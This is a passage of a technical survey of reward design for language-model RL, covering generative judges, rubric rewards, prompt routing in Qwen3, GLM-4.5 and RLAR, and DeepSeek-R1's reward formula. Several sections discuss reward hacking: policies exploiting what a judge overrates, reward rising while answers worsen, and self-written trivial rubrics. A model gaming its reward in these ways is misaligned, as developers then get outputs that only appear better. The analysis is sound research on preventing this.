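The preference model still beats every version of DeepSeek-GRM on both parts of PPE, which test predicting which chatbot people will vote for and judging tasks with checkable answers. On pairs of programs from one coding benchmark, DeepSeek-GRM was right 50.1% of the time in a single run, no better than chance, and only 50.8% with filtered voting, compared with 68.8% for the preference model. DeepSeek-GRM's advantage comes from breadth. On RMB's harmlessness pairs, it scored 76.1%, compared with 51.0% for the preference model.

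Liu and colleagues also argue that voting can replace model size, since the 27-billion-parameter judge scored 88.5 on RewardBench with 32 votes, while a 671-billion-parameter version scored 88.4 in one run. The comparison favors voting, however, because the larger judge was trained without the RL stage and on only 50,000 filtered critiques.

### Three other designs

Several groups published trained judges within weeks of DeepSeek-GRM. These judges differ mainly in their training data, whether they score responses one at a time or in pairs, and where their criteria come from.

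| Judge | Training | Scoring | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | Filtered critiques, then RL on 237,000 preference and correctness examples | One number per response | Written by the judge for each prompt |
| RM-R1 | About 9,000 reasoning traces from stronger models, then RL on public preference pairs | Picks one of two | Written by the judge for chat; for reasoning tasks it solves the problem first |
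| J1 | RL on 22,000 synthetic pairs | Picks one of two; a variant scores singly | Emerge in the judge's reasoning |
| R3 | Fine-tuning on 4,000 or 14,000 examples with reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 | Single scores, pairs or yes/no | Supplied as input |

In *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), the judge first classifies each request. For a chat request, it writes a weighted rubric and justifies the weights. When comparing two lists of sickle-cell disease symptoms, it assigned 40% to accuracy, 30% to comprehensiveness, 20% to clarity and 10% to helpfulness, then rejected the list that included atypical symptoms. For mathematics or code, it solves the problem itself and uses its solution as the standard.

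The ablation adds one ingredient at a time to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model scored 85.8 on RewardBench before this training, and plain RL on correct verdicts raised the score to 89.5. Adding instructions to write a rubric or a solution raised it to 90.1, having the model classify requests raised it to 90.8, and learning from stronger models' reasoning raised it to 91.4. Plain RL therefore accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained, while writing criteria accounts for 0.6.

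*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang et al., 2025) removes the need for human preference labels. For each chat pair, the researchers made the worse response by having a model answer an altered version of the instruction, which yields a fluent answer to the wrong question. For mathematics, they used solutions with wrong final answers. Pairwise judges often change their verdict when the two responses swap places, so the researchers trained on both orders and gave a reward of 1 only if the judge got both right. They also trained a single-score variant on the same pairs. It rates each response separately from 0 to 10 and earns a reward if the better response gets the higher rating.

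On the two PPE sets combined, the 70-billion-parameter J1 scored 69.6, compared with 65.2 for DeepSeek-GRM with filtered voting. Part of this lead comes from J1's base model, Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 65.8 before any judge training. Voting over 32 samples added 0.8 points to the large J1 and 1.5 to the 8-billion-parameter version, about as little as voting helped DeepSeek-GRM.

*R3* (Anugraha, Tang and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge to apply whatever rubric it receives rather than write its own, so a developer can change the criteria without retraining. A judge trained this way depends a good deal on the rubrics and even more on reasoning. Removing the rubrics lowered accuracy on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle errors and resistance to style, from 83.5 to 76.3, and removing the reasoning traces lowered it further, to 71.2.

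Small differences between these papers' results mean little. DeepSeek-R1, used as a judge without further training, scores 84.9 on RewardBench in DeepSeek-GRM's paper (on a sample of 300 pairs), 89.3 in R3's and 90.6 in J1's. That range is wider than most gaps between the specialised judges.

### From better judges to better policies

A higher benchmark score doesn't show that a judge will train a better policy. The benchmark's responses stay fixed, while a policy in training keeps changing and produces more of whatever the judge overrates. Liu and colleagues trained no policy with DeepSeek-GRM and list its use in RL as future work. DeepSeek later used a generative reward model for the general prompts in *DeepSeek-V3.2*. This shows that the approach is workable in a large run, but it isn't a controlled comparison with other reward models.

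Anugraha and colleagues compared judges by the policies they produce. For each judge, they trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on that judge's preferences, using the same set of chat prompts each time. They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without an RL loop. GPT-4.1 mini then graded the resulting policies on two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and WildBench.

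| Source of preferences | Judge's RewardBench score | Judge's RM-Bench score | Policy's MT-Bench score | Policy's WildBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 5.75 | 15.70 |
| RM-R1, 14B | 88.9 | 81.5 | 5.98 | 20.42 |
| RM-R1, 32B | 90.9 | 83.9 | 6.01 | 22.28 |
| R3, 4B | 87.5 | 80.6 | 5.95 | 22.00 |
| R3, 8B | 88.8 | 81.4 | 6.13 | 21.67 |

Every judge improved the policy, but the judges' ranking on reward benchmarks was a poor guide to the ranking of their policies. The smallest R3 judge has the lowest scores on both reward benchmarks, yet its policy scored 1.6 points higher on WildBench than the 14B RM-R1's policy and came within 0.3 points of the 32B RM-R1's. GPT-4.1 mini also helped to write R3's training data, which could favour R3's policies slightly. With four judges and such small gaps, this is weak evidence in either direction, but it doesn't support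 the assumption that two more points on RewardBench will improve the trained model.

Most of the 2026 successors use one model to write the rubric and another to apply it. *EvoRubrics* (2026) tests its rubric writer separately on 1,147 pairs with human labels and in policy training. The strongest policy result among these successors comes from *RubricArmor* (2026), which generated rubrics for 2,000 real chat requests with several competing methods and used each method's rubrics as the reward in GRPO runs on three Qwen models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Every method improved on the starting policies on two benchmarks of open-ended responses, and RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and metric.

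This supports the claim that better criteria train better policies, at least for small models and when compared with another rubric writer. It is consistent with Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench experiment, in which rubrics written by a model without a reference answer beat a plain rating by 8 points. Neither *RubricArmor*'s comparison nor the DPO experiment includes a preference model trained on the same data, which is the alternative a developer would give up by using generated rubrics.

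However, rubric-based RL can raise the reward while the answers get worse, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports. Its remedy is to condense rubrics of 20 to 30 narrow items into two to five broader dimensions, presumably because a policy can satisfy narrow items without answering well.

### Cost, drift and shared blind spots

Liu and colleagues concede that generative judges are far less efficient than preference models of the same size, and that this limits their use in large RL runs. A training step the size of R1-Zero's has 32 groups of 16 responses. If DeepSeek-GRM can judge 16 responses at once, it needs 32 calls to judge every group once, and 1,024 to collect 32 votes on each group. A pairwise judge would need 3,840 calls to compare every pair within each group once. Each call also produces about a page of text.

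These costs are manageable in small runs. *Autorubric* (2026) describes 50 steps of RL on a 4-billion-parameter model, in which Gemini 3 Flash scored every response against about seven expert-written criteria. Judging cost around $12 in total, or about a tenth of a cent per response at 256 responses per step. At the same price, 32 votes per response would have cost nearly $400. Votes can run in parallel, so eight take little longer than one. Liu and colleagues also suggest writing the principles in advance and storing them, which leaves less text to generate at each step. Judging isn't the only constraint, however. In the *Autorubric* run, the average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then declined.

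A judge that writes its own criteria may also drift, applying different criteria each time. In the JavaScript example, the first judgement gave 20% of the weight to output format, while the other two left format out and gave 30% to code structure and readability. This would matter most if the judge scored each response in a group separately, since a response could then earn a positive advantage because its criteria were easier. DeepSeek-GRM avoids this problem by scoring all the responses in one call under one set of criteria, and voting averages out the remaining variation.

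Some variation may even be useful. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats each rubric as a sample from a distribution of reasonable rubrics, and reward hacking as overfitting to a single brittle one. On this view, a stored rubric removes the drift but gives the policy a fixed target to exploit. Drift also seems to cause fewer errors than misapplied criteria do. All three JavaScript judgements gave correctness a 40% weight, and the first failed because the judge misread the code. Liu and colleagues examined ten incorrect verdicts from each benchmark and found that the principles were mostly sound, though the weights were sometimes wrong. The judge erred mainly because it could not reliably count, match patterns or supply specialist knowledge.

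The hardest objection to answer is that the judge may have the same gaps in knowledge as the policy. If neither model can recognize that a claim is false, the judge won't write a criterion that exposes it, and 32 votes will repeat the omission. One of DeepSeek-GRM's published failures comes close to this. A user complains that a list of live cryptocurrency prices is wrong. One response says it has no access to live data, and the other supplies a new list of prices. DeepSeek-GRM made price accuracy its heaviest criterion and scored the second response well on it, although it couldn't check any of the prices. It still preferred the first response overall. The benchmark counts that preference as an error, though its label looks more doubtful than DeepSeek-GRM's verdict.

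The risk is greatest when the judge and the policy are the same model, as with DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2's critic. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) moves partly in this direction by having the policy research and write the rubrics for its own further training. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) warns that a model rewarded for meeting its own criteria may write trivial ones, but this did not clearly happen in its experiments. Training on self-written rubrics alone and training on reference rubrics alone each did better on three of six reported scores, and the largest gap was 2.7 points. The method also discourages very short or redundant rubrics, which may have helped prevent trivial ones.

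More reliable remedies add information that the judge lacks. In *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026), a rubric writer given only the question learns to imitate a teacher that is also given the reference answer, so some of the answer's content can shape the criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* trains its judge to match the median score of several frontier models on each criterion, which reduces the effect of any one model's errors but not of errors the models share. The simplest and most effective remedy in these experiments was to give DeepSeek-GRM the right answer, which raised its accuracy on PPE Correctness from 59.8% to 91.6%. In comparison, 32 votes raised it to 60.4% and the best filtered vote to 65.2%.

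## Routing: which reward source scores which prompt

During training, a judge gets a reference answer only if the pipeline sends the prompt to a grader that uses one. Developers route prompts in roughly three ways. They assign a reward source to each dataset in advance, use a classifier to label each prompt, or have a model pick a scorer and build a new one if none fits.

### Qwen3's general RL stage

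The more than 20 tasks in Qwen3's general RL stage target five abilities. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the Qwen team scored them with three types of reward:

- Rules, which the team values for their precision and their resistance to reward hacking.
- Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an earlier Qwen model, which acts as a reference-based judge and so avoids the rules' false negatives.
- A preference model, which scores responses without a reference answer.

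The team never lists which reward goes with which task. It says it uses rules for instruction following and format. It also says the preference model improves engagement and helpfulness, which closely matches the team's description of preference alignment. The other pairings below are inferences.

| Ability | What the stage trains | Likely reward | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Meeting requirements on content, format, length and structured output | Rules | Stated |
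| Format following | Turning visible reasoning on or off when a flag in the prompt asks for it, and separating it from the answer | Rules | Stated |
| Preference alignment | Helpfulness, engagement and style on open-ended queries | Preference model | Nearly stated |
| Agent ability | Calling tools over several turns in a real environment | Rules on the calls or the outcome | Inferred |
| Specialised scenarios | For example, answering accurately from retrieved documents | Reference-based judge | Inferred |

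Even the stated pairings may be incomplete. Rules can only partly check the content requirements in instruction following, so another grader probably helps there. The team also does not say whether one prompt can receive several rewards or how many prompts each task contributed.

Only the two largest models, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3-32B, went through this stage. The six smaller ones learned by imitating larger models.

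### What general RL gained and lost

The Qwen team tested Qwen3-32B after each of its last three training stages. Stage 2 is reasoning RL, stage 3 is fine-tuning that lets one model answer either with visible reasoning first (*thinking mode*) or without it (non-thinking mode), and stage 4 is general RL. The scores below are for thinking mode, except the last column, which gives the stage 4 change in non-thinking mode.

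| Benchmark | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Change in stage 3 | Change in stage 4 | Stage 4 change, non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 | +2.6 | +4.4 | +4.3 |
| IF-Eval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | +5.4 | +6.6 | +4.8 |
| Multi-IF (instructions in eight languages) | 61.4 | 64.6 | 73.0 | +3.2 | +8.4 | +5.5 |
| CounterFactQA (questions with false premises)* | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 | +10.9 | +6.8 | +2.1 |
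| ToolUse* | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 | +7.1 | +15.1 | +13.3 |
| BFCL v3 (tool calling) | 69.0 | 68.4 | 70.3 | −0.6 | +1.9 | +1.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 | +0.2 | −0.6 | +4.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | −1.9 | −0.5 | +2.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | −1.2 | −1.5 | +0.2 |

*The Qwen team's own unpublished benchmarks.

General RL improved instruction following, open-ended chat and tool use in both modes. The score on an in-house test of whether the model switches modes when told to also rose, from 88.7 to 98.9. Some of the largest gains should be given less weight, though. The in-house tool-use benchmark rose by 15.1 points, but the public one rose by only 1.9. The in-house benchmark measures whether the model recognises when a call is needed and gets its format and parameters right, which is probably close to what the stage rewarded.

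In thinking mode, performance on mathematics and code got slightly worse over the two stages. The AIME score fell by 2.4 points, 1.9 of them in stage 3. The LiveCodeBench score fell by 2.7 points, 1.5 of them during general RL. Stage 3 was supervised fine-tuning with no reward, so a conflict between rewards can't explain the losses in that stage.

General RL may not have caused any of the AIME loss. The Qwen team sampled 64 answers to each of 30 problems, so the half point attributed to general RL is about 10 answers out of 1,920, well within sampling noise. LiveCodeBench gives somewhat better evidence that general RL lowered performance, but the drop is only 1.5 points in one model.

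The team conjectures that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised ability on hard problems, and it accepted this loss to make the model more versatile. It gives the same explanation for both stages and offers no experiment that tests it. The non-thinking results complicate the explanation a little, because general RL raised AIME by 2.5 points and GPQA-Diamond by 4.3 when the model answered without visible reasoning. The damage from general RL therefore doesn't seem to have been to the model's knowledge of mathematics or science.

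Current Qwen models may use a different stage. The Qwen3.5-4B model card describes RL "scaled across million-agent environments", which suggests more emphasis on agent tasks. It doesn't indicate how Qwen now scores chat replies. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) cites blog posts for Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6, and *RELAY* (2026) cites a model card for Qwen3.8-27B, so there may be no newer technical report with a comparable description.

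### Fixed labels: GLM-4.5

With fixed labels, developers sort prompts into datasets before training and attach a reward to each one. Qwen3's list of tasks suggests this arrangement, and DeepSeek-V3.2's split between reasoning, agent and general prompts is a coarse version of it. A more detailed example comes from *GLM-4.5* (2025), the report on GLM-5's predecessor, which divides general RL into four parts:

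| Part | Prompts | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic RL | About 5,000, balanced across 139 narrow categories | A preference model and a judge model with rubrics |
| Instruction-following RL | Difficult instructions covering 151 types of constraint | Rules, a trained reward model and a critique model |
| Function-calling RL | Tool tasks with a correct call annotated at each step | A rule that compares the call with the annotation |
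| Pathology RL | Prompts likely to trigger language mixing, repetition or formatting mistakes | Penalties for those faults |

The holistic part contains a second routing decision. The judge model uses one kind of rubric for prompts with an objectively correct answer and another for prompts without one. The GLM-4.5 team then combines the judge's feedback with the preference model's score, but publishes no formula.

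A function call earned a reward of 1 only if its format was correct and its name, parameters and every other field matched the annotation exactly. A call with the date "27 June 2024" would get 0 if the annotation had "2024-06-27", even if the tool accepted both. For longer tool tasks, where many sequences of calls can succeed, the team gave a reward of 1 if the format was correct and the task was completed. They checked completion using either the environment's rules or a judge model.

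The team included the single-step tasks in the general RL run because their outputs were about as long as those of the other tasks in the run, and training on them converged at a similar speed. It trained separate specialist models on the longer tasks, then distilled those models into the main model.

Pathology RL solves a problem that a better grader couldn't. The faults it targets often appear in fewer than 1% of outputs. At a rate of 1%, a group of 16 responses has only a 15% chance of containing even one faulty response, so in 85% of groups the penalty would treat every response alike and teach the policy nothing. If developers collect prompts that trigger the fault 30% of the time, nearly every group will contain both faulty and clean responses. (The 30% is an invented figure.)

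The evidence for GLM-4.5's mixture of rewards is thin. In a run on instruction following alone, the score on a separate benchmark rose along with the reward for about 1,000 steps, and the team saw no clear sign of reward hacking. The team credits the combination of rules, reward model and critique model, but the run used all three, so it can't show whether rules alone would have done as well.

Fixed labels add no computation during training, and a developer can inspect the whole scheme in advance. But they describe the dataset and may miss the requirements of an individual prompt. For example, a writing dataset can contain a request for exactly 200 words, and a reward chosen for writing quality may not measure length. *GLM-5* describes the goals of its general RL as qualities instead of tasks: correctness, emotional intelligence, and task-specific quality. Most requests involve more than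 one of these.

### Classifiers

A classifier labels each prompt, so prompts from mixed sources, such as logs of user requests, need no manual sorting. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* uses a small model, Qwen3-4B, as the classifier and assigns a general category when the prompt's intent is unclear. The label only selects instructions for another model that writes the rubric, so a wrong label is a fairly mild failure that makes the rubric less suitable.

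Classification errors matter more when the label selects the grader, because a classifier with high overall accuracy can still send a rarely used grader a large share of prompts that it cannot score. Suppose 20% of prompts are mathematics problems, and a classifier that is 95% accurate on both mathematics and other prompts sends those it labels as mathematics to an answer checker. The checker correctly receives 19% of all prompts and mistakenly receives up to 4%, so as many as one in six of its prompts may have no answer that it can check. If only 5% of all prompts were mathematics, that proportion could reach a half.

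### A router that builds its own scorers: RLAR

*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the router, GPT-5 by default. For each query, the router either selects a grader from a library or requests a new one to add to it. The library starts with one general preference model.

For tasks that depend on taste or nuance, one agent creates a new grader by searching the model repository Hugging Face for a preference model of up to about 10 billion parameters, downloading it and wrapping it in a standard interface. For tasks with objective answers, another agent considers up to five scoring schemes and writes a Python program for the best one. Before a grader enters the library, a final check compares the downloaded model's description with its documentation, or runs the Python program.

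Feng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B for 80 steps of GRPO on mathematics, code, translation and chat. They compared RLAR with baselines that used one grader for every prompt, and with a baseline that chose the grader using fixed labels they had designed. The fixed-label baseline scored mathematics with a numeric answer check, code with unit tests and chat with a preference model. For translation, it averaged a word-overlap score and a specialised preference model's score.

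| Reward | Llama average | Qwen average | Qwen on GSM8K | Qwen on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 37.8 | 29.1 | 32.0 | 19.8 |
| General preference model (Llama-based) | 23.5 | 29.3 | 0.0 | 35.8 |
| General preference model (Qwen-based) | 31.7 | 33.5 | 0.0 | 67.0 |
| Translation preference model | 17.3 | 35.1 | 0.0 | 72.6 |
| Generative critic, 8B | 34.1 | 39.1 | 51.7 | 58.0 |
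| GPT-5 as judge | 39.9 | 45.9 | 92.0 | 56.2 |
| Fixed labels | 33.6 | 44.4 | 95.3 | 53.8 |
| RLAR | 41.7 | 47.2 | 93.7 | 59.8 |

RLAR has the best average for both policies, but the margins are weaker evidence for routing than they appear. Its lead over fixed labels on Qwen is 2.8 points, and 1.6 come from one benchmark of 223 programming problems, where RLAR scored 23.3 and fixed labels 8.5. Feng and colleagues attribute the lead on reasoning tasks to the extra test cases and format checks in RLAR's generated programs, but a developer could add both to a fixed-label system.

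Other results give reason for caution about the whole comparison. Fixed labels lowered Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, from 60.5 to 42.4, even though the reward for those problems checked the final number. Qwen's best MATH score came from a preference model built for translation. Feng and colleagues report a relative gain of 61.9% for RLAR on Qwen3-8B, but the model started at only 19.8 on MATH. The Qwen team reports 87.4 for the same model on a 500-problem subset of MATH, even without visible reasoning. Much of the improvement probably came from the model recovering the answer format and finishing its reasoning within the length limit.

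In a separate test of selection alone, Feng and colleagues took 400 items from RewardBench 2, each with one good response and three worse ones. They used a router to pick which of 50 preference models would favour the good response strongly enough to pass.

| Method | Items passed |
|---|---|
| Random choice of model | 78.4% |
| Best single model | 87.2% |
| Router using GPT-4o | 88.2% |
| Router using GPT-5.1 | 90.4% |
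| Perfect choice for every item | 93.5% |

The GPT-5.1 router achieved about half of the possible gain over the best single model, roughly 13 more items out of 400. Averaging several models' scores did worse as the number of models grew, falling to 51.5% with all 50. That comparison is a little unfair to averaging, because preference models score on arbitrary scales and the pass mark depended on the size of the score differences.

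It is also unclear how much RLAR relied on its generated programs. The agent wrote 118 programs, of which 112 ran correctly, but learned reward models handled 96.4% of the calls during training, and one model alone handled 52.5%. About half of the training prompts listed for the main experiment are mathematics or code, where the programs should have been most useful. These percentages may come from a different mixture of data, since the same appendix discusses summaries and essays, which the main experiment doesn't include.

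A router of this kind brings risks that fixed labels avoid. RLAR relies on the descriptions that developers publish with their reward models, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an outdated or misleading description could distort the selection. The router must also use the same grader for every response to a prompt, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score, which only makes sense if the scores share a scale. RLAR's formal definition includes the response among the router's inputs, so two responses to the same prompt could in principle go to different graders.

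### Misrouting the refund request

Misrouting means sending a prompt to a grader that can't detect the errors that matter for it. It could happen to the refund request in at least three ways (the numbers are invented, with groups of 16 replies):

- *No signal.* A label such as "format task" sends the request to rules that check only the language and the word count. Once the policy meets both requirements every time, all the advantages are zero. The run spends computation on the prompt and learns nothing about clauses or manners.
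- *A signal in the wrong direction.* A label such as "writing" sends it to a preference model. Suppose half of the replies cite the right clause and read slightly more stiffly, averaging 1.9, while the others average 2.1. If the group's standard deviation is 0.5, replies with the right clause get an average advantage of −0.2 and the rest get +0.2. Each update pushes the policy slightly towards wrong clauses, and the reward rises as it does so.
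- *A lucky match.* A classifier notices the number in the policy clause and sends the request to a mathematics checker that looks for "7.2" in a box. One reply happens to put the clause number in a box. It gets an advantage of +3.87 and the others get −0.26, so a rare quirk of formatting receives a very strong push.

The second case is the most dangerous because the reward curve looks normal. A developer would notice the problem only by checking the replies with a different grader.

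In Feng and colleagues' experiments, GSM8K prompts asked for the final answer after four hash marks, and MATH prompts asked for it in a box. When a single preference model scored everything, Qwen3-8B learned to put all its answers in boxes, and its GSM8K score fell to zero with each of the three preference models. The score fell because the reward didn't enforce a formatting instruction that a program could easily check, not because the model had become worse at arithmetic. In another experiment, the researchers kept RLAR's graders but picked one at random for each prompt, and performance fell on almost every benchmark.

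However, using GPT-5 to score every prompt, without routing, still brought the policy to 92.0 on GSM8K, and average scores for both policies were within 2 points of RLAR's. A strong general judge can therefore avoid some of the errors that routing is meant to prevent. But training with GPT-5 as the judge used about 120 million API tokens and 288 GPU hours, compared with 23.7 million tokens and 72 GPU hours for RLAR. Part of the case for routing is that it uses resource-intensive judges only for the prompts that need them.

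### Routing each criterion separately

No single grader suits every part of the refund request, so better labels can't fully solve the problem. A pipeline can instead divide the request into criteria and route each one to a suitable grader. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* does this by sending checkable rubric items to verifiers. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* divides the criteria before training. GPT-5 writes a weighted rubric for each prompt, while a smaller model extracts hard constraints, such as length limits and required phrases, and turns them into programs.

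During training, each response gets up to three scores between 0 and 1. The programs give $s_c$, the share of hard constraints that the response meets. A judge gives $s_r$, the weighted average over the rubric, counting each criterion as 1, 0.5 or 0. The same judge model also rates the response as a whole, which gives $s_g$. For prompts with hard constraints, the reward is

$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

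where $\alpha$ is the weight of the overall rating. If a prompt has no hard constraints, $s_c$ drops out and the denominator becomes $1+\alpha$. The researchers keep an overall rating because criteria scored one at a time can miss how the parts of a response fit together.

Training four policies on 13,000 prompts for instruction following, writing and decision support raised their averages over five benchmarks by 4.7 to 8.7 points. These gains are relative to the starting policies, so they measure the effect of the whole method, not of splitting up the prompt alone. A test of the reward on fixed responses comes closer to isolating that effect. Qwen3-30B-A3B rose from 66.3 to 78.1 on RewardBench 2 when it scored responses through this system. Its largest gain, from 34.4 to 53.8, was on precise instruction following, where programs should help most. The stronger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gained less,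 from 80.0 to 85.1.

For the refund request, programs would check the language and length, and the rubric judge would assess the clause and tone. However, this method builds its criteria from the prompt alone, and the prompt asks for "the right policy clause" without naming it, so the judge may be unable to tell a right clause from a wrong one.

The table below shows the effect on the three replies from the first section. Reply A is in French and cites the right clause but is curt, reply B is in gracious French but cites the wrong clause, and reply C is gracious and correct but in English. The rubric gives the clause twice the weight of politeness, $\alpha$ is 1, and the overall ratings are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5 (all invented). Each advantage is the reward minus the group mean, because the researchers did not divide by the standard deviation.

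| Reply | Reward if the judge knows the clause | Advantage | Reward if the judge accepts any clause | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | +0.09 | 0.81 | +0.02 |
| B | 0.68 | −0.04 | 0.90 | +0.11 |
| C | 0.67 | −0.05 | 0.67 | −0.13 |

If the judge lacks the right information, the combined reward favours reply B most strongly, even though the pipeline sent every criterion to a suitable type of grader. Giving the judge the company's policy, or a reference answer that names the clause, for that one criterion fixes this, and the combined reward then favours only reply A.

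## What DeepSeek adds together and what it routes

A published formula doesn't always show whether a pipeline adds scores together or routes each prompt to a single scorer. DeepSeek has described the rewards behind four successive models, V3, R1, V3.2 and V4. It writes R1's reward as a sum of three terms, but most of that sum is routing.

### DeepSeek-V3 as its own judge

DeepSeek already used a mixed reward to train DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. It used rules for questions that an external tool could check, such as some mathematics and coding problems, and model-based rewards for the rest. For open-ended questions, DeepSeek had V3 judge its own answers using written principles, an approach known as constitutional AI, and used its votes as feedback.

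DeepSeek tested V3's judgement on RewardBench. A single verdict was right 87.0% of the time on average, and a majority vote over six verdicts was right 89.6%. Voting removed a fifth of the mistakes, about as much as 32 votes did for DeepSeek-GRM on the same benchmark. Nearly half of the gain came from reasoning pairs, where accuracy rose from 84.3% to 89.2%. On hard chat pairs, which are closer to the questions V3 had to judge in training, accuracy rose from 79.8% to 82.6%. DeepSeek says this feedback markedly improved V3's performance in subjective evaluations but gives no figure.

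### R1's reward equation

R1 followed in January 2025. Its first RL stage covered reasoning, and its second was the general RL stage. For a batch of data in that second stage, *DeepSeek-R1* gives the reward as

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

$$R_{\text{reasoning}} = R_{\text{rule}}, \qquad R_{\text{general}} = R_{\text{reward model}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

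The rule-based reward, carried over from R1-Zero, is itself the sum of two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the right tags. The language term is the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language.

Taken literally, the equation applies all three terms to every response. Suppose a preference model gives invented scores of 1.3 to a correct but dry solution to a mathematics problem and 2.6 to a charming but wrong one. If the correct solution earns one point for accuracy, the totals are 2.3 and 2.6, and training pushes the policy towards the wrong answer.

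DeepSeek almost certainly didn't add the reasoning and general rewards together for the same response. It drew the prompts from separate datasets: about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in code, 22,000 in science, 15,000 in logic and 66,000 general ones, such as creative writing and role-play. A short story has no reference answer, so nobody can compute an accuracy term for it. DeepSeek also says it avoids neural reward models on reasoning tasks because it had observed reward hacking in large-scale RL and because retraining such models takes a lot of computation. As weaker evidence, the format reward appears in both the reasoning and general terms, so a response that received both would earn it twice for the same tags.

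General prompts split once more. DeepSeek assigns each one to either a helpfulness dataset or a safety dataset, and the prompt gets only that dataset's reward. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the reward is therefore probably

$$R(x,y) = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{language}} + \begin{cases} R_{\text{accuracy}} & \text{if } x \text{ is a reasoning prompt} \\ R_{\text{helpful}} & \text{if } x \text{ is in the helpfulness dataset} \\ R_{\text{safety}} & \text{if } x \text{ is in the safety dataset} \end{cases}$$

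R1 routes each prompt to one of the three scores for substance, then adds two scores for presentation. The published sum still works as shorthand if the terms that don't apply to a prompt are set to zero, because adding the same constant to the reward of every response in a group doesn't change the advantages.

Routing has a drawback for prompts that raise both helpfulness and safety concerns. A question about the largest safe dose of a painkiller could plausibly go into either dataset. In the safety dataset, a flat refusal would probably score well, since the reward has no term for whether the reply helped. In the helpfulness dataset, a fluent answer with a dangerous figure would lose points only if the helpfulness model detected the error. Adding the two scores would have covered both concerns, but DeepSeek would then have had to decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety.

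### The terms that R1 does add

The format term probably matters most early in training. Once every response in a group uses the tags correctly, the term is the same for all of them and cancels out.

The language term can keep influencing updates for longer. Suppose 16 responses to a mathematics problem are all correct and well formatted, but four of them have 5% of their words in another language. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the twelve responses entirely in the target language an advantage of +0.58 and the other four an advantage of −1.73. Twelve right answers and four wrong ones would get the same advantages. The language term has this much effect only when the other terms are tied. If some answers are wrong, accuracy dominates, because a few stray words lower the reward by hundredths of a point and a wrong answer lowers it by a whole point.

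DeepSeek tested the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Language consistency gradually declined during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. Mathematics performance was about the same in both runs, and coding was slightly worse with the reward.

The accuracy rules have gaps as well. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the RL data because their correctness is hard to determine. The science questions are multiple-choice with four to eight options, so a random guess earns the full accuracy reward 12.5% to 25% of the time.

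R1's training software has a similar division. One module loads the reward models onto GPUs and scores responses with them, while another runs code, matches answers and checks formats. The rule checks don't need a model in GPU memory, but they tend to be slow, so DeepSeek runs them while the other modules run.

### The two reward models

The scorers in R1's general stage also differ in which part of the response they receive.

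| Reward | Prompts | Part of the response it scores | How DeepSeek built the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Reasoning | Final answer or program | Answer matching and tests |
| Helpfulness | General, helpfulness dataset | Final summary only | Preference model trained on 66,000 pairs |
| Safety | General, safety dataset | Reasoning and summary | Model trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, labelled safe or unsafe |
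| Format | All | Tags around the reasoning | Rule |
| Language | All | Reasoning | Word count |

To build the helpfulness model, DeepSeek had V3 judge two responses to each query. V3 first wrote its own answer, compared both responses with it, and chose one of five verdicts, ranging from "significantly better" for one response to "significantly better" for the other, with a tie in the middle. It judged each pair four times with the responses in random order to reduce position bias. DeepSeek averaged the four judgements and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. It also made the preferred and rejected responses comparable in length across the dataset, to limit the length bias that preference models often learn.

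The reward model's preferences therefore come most directly from V3, whose blind spots could carry over into the reward. But the reward model needs only one pass to score a response, whereas V3 would have had to write out several judgements.

Keeping only clear differences probably made the labels more reliable, but it also removed pairs of similar quality. If the five possible verdicts run from −2 to +2 (DeepSeek doesn't give the values), four verdicts of "slightly better" average exactly 1, so the filter would have removed the pair. During RL, the reward model has to rank 16 responses that the same policy wrote to the same prompt, and many of them will differ only slightly.

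DeepSeek trained the safety model on individual responses instead of pairs, labelling each one safe or unsafe according to a set of guidelines. The model's score has a clearer meaning than a preference score, which only ranks responses to the same prompt.

DeepSeek gave the helpfulness model only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. It gave the safety model the reasoning too, because harmful content can appear there. The helpfulness reward still affects the reasoning, however, because every token in a response shares one advantage. A high-scoring summary therefore also makes the reasoning before it more probable, regardless of its quality.

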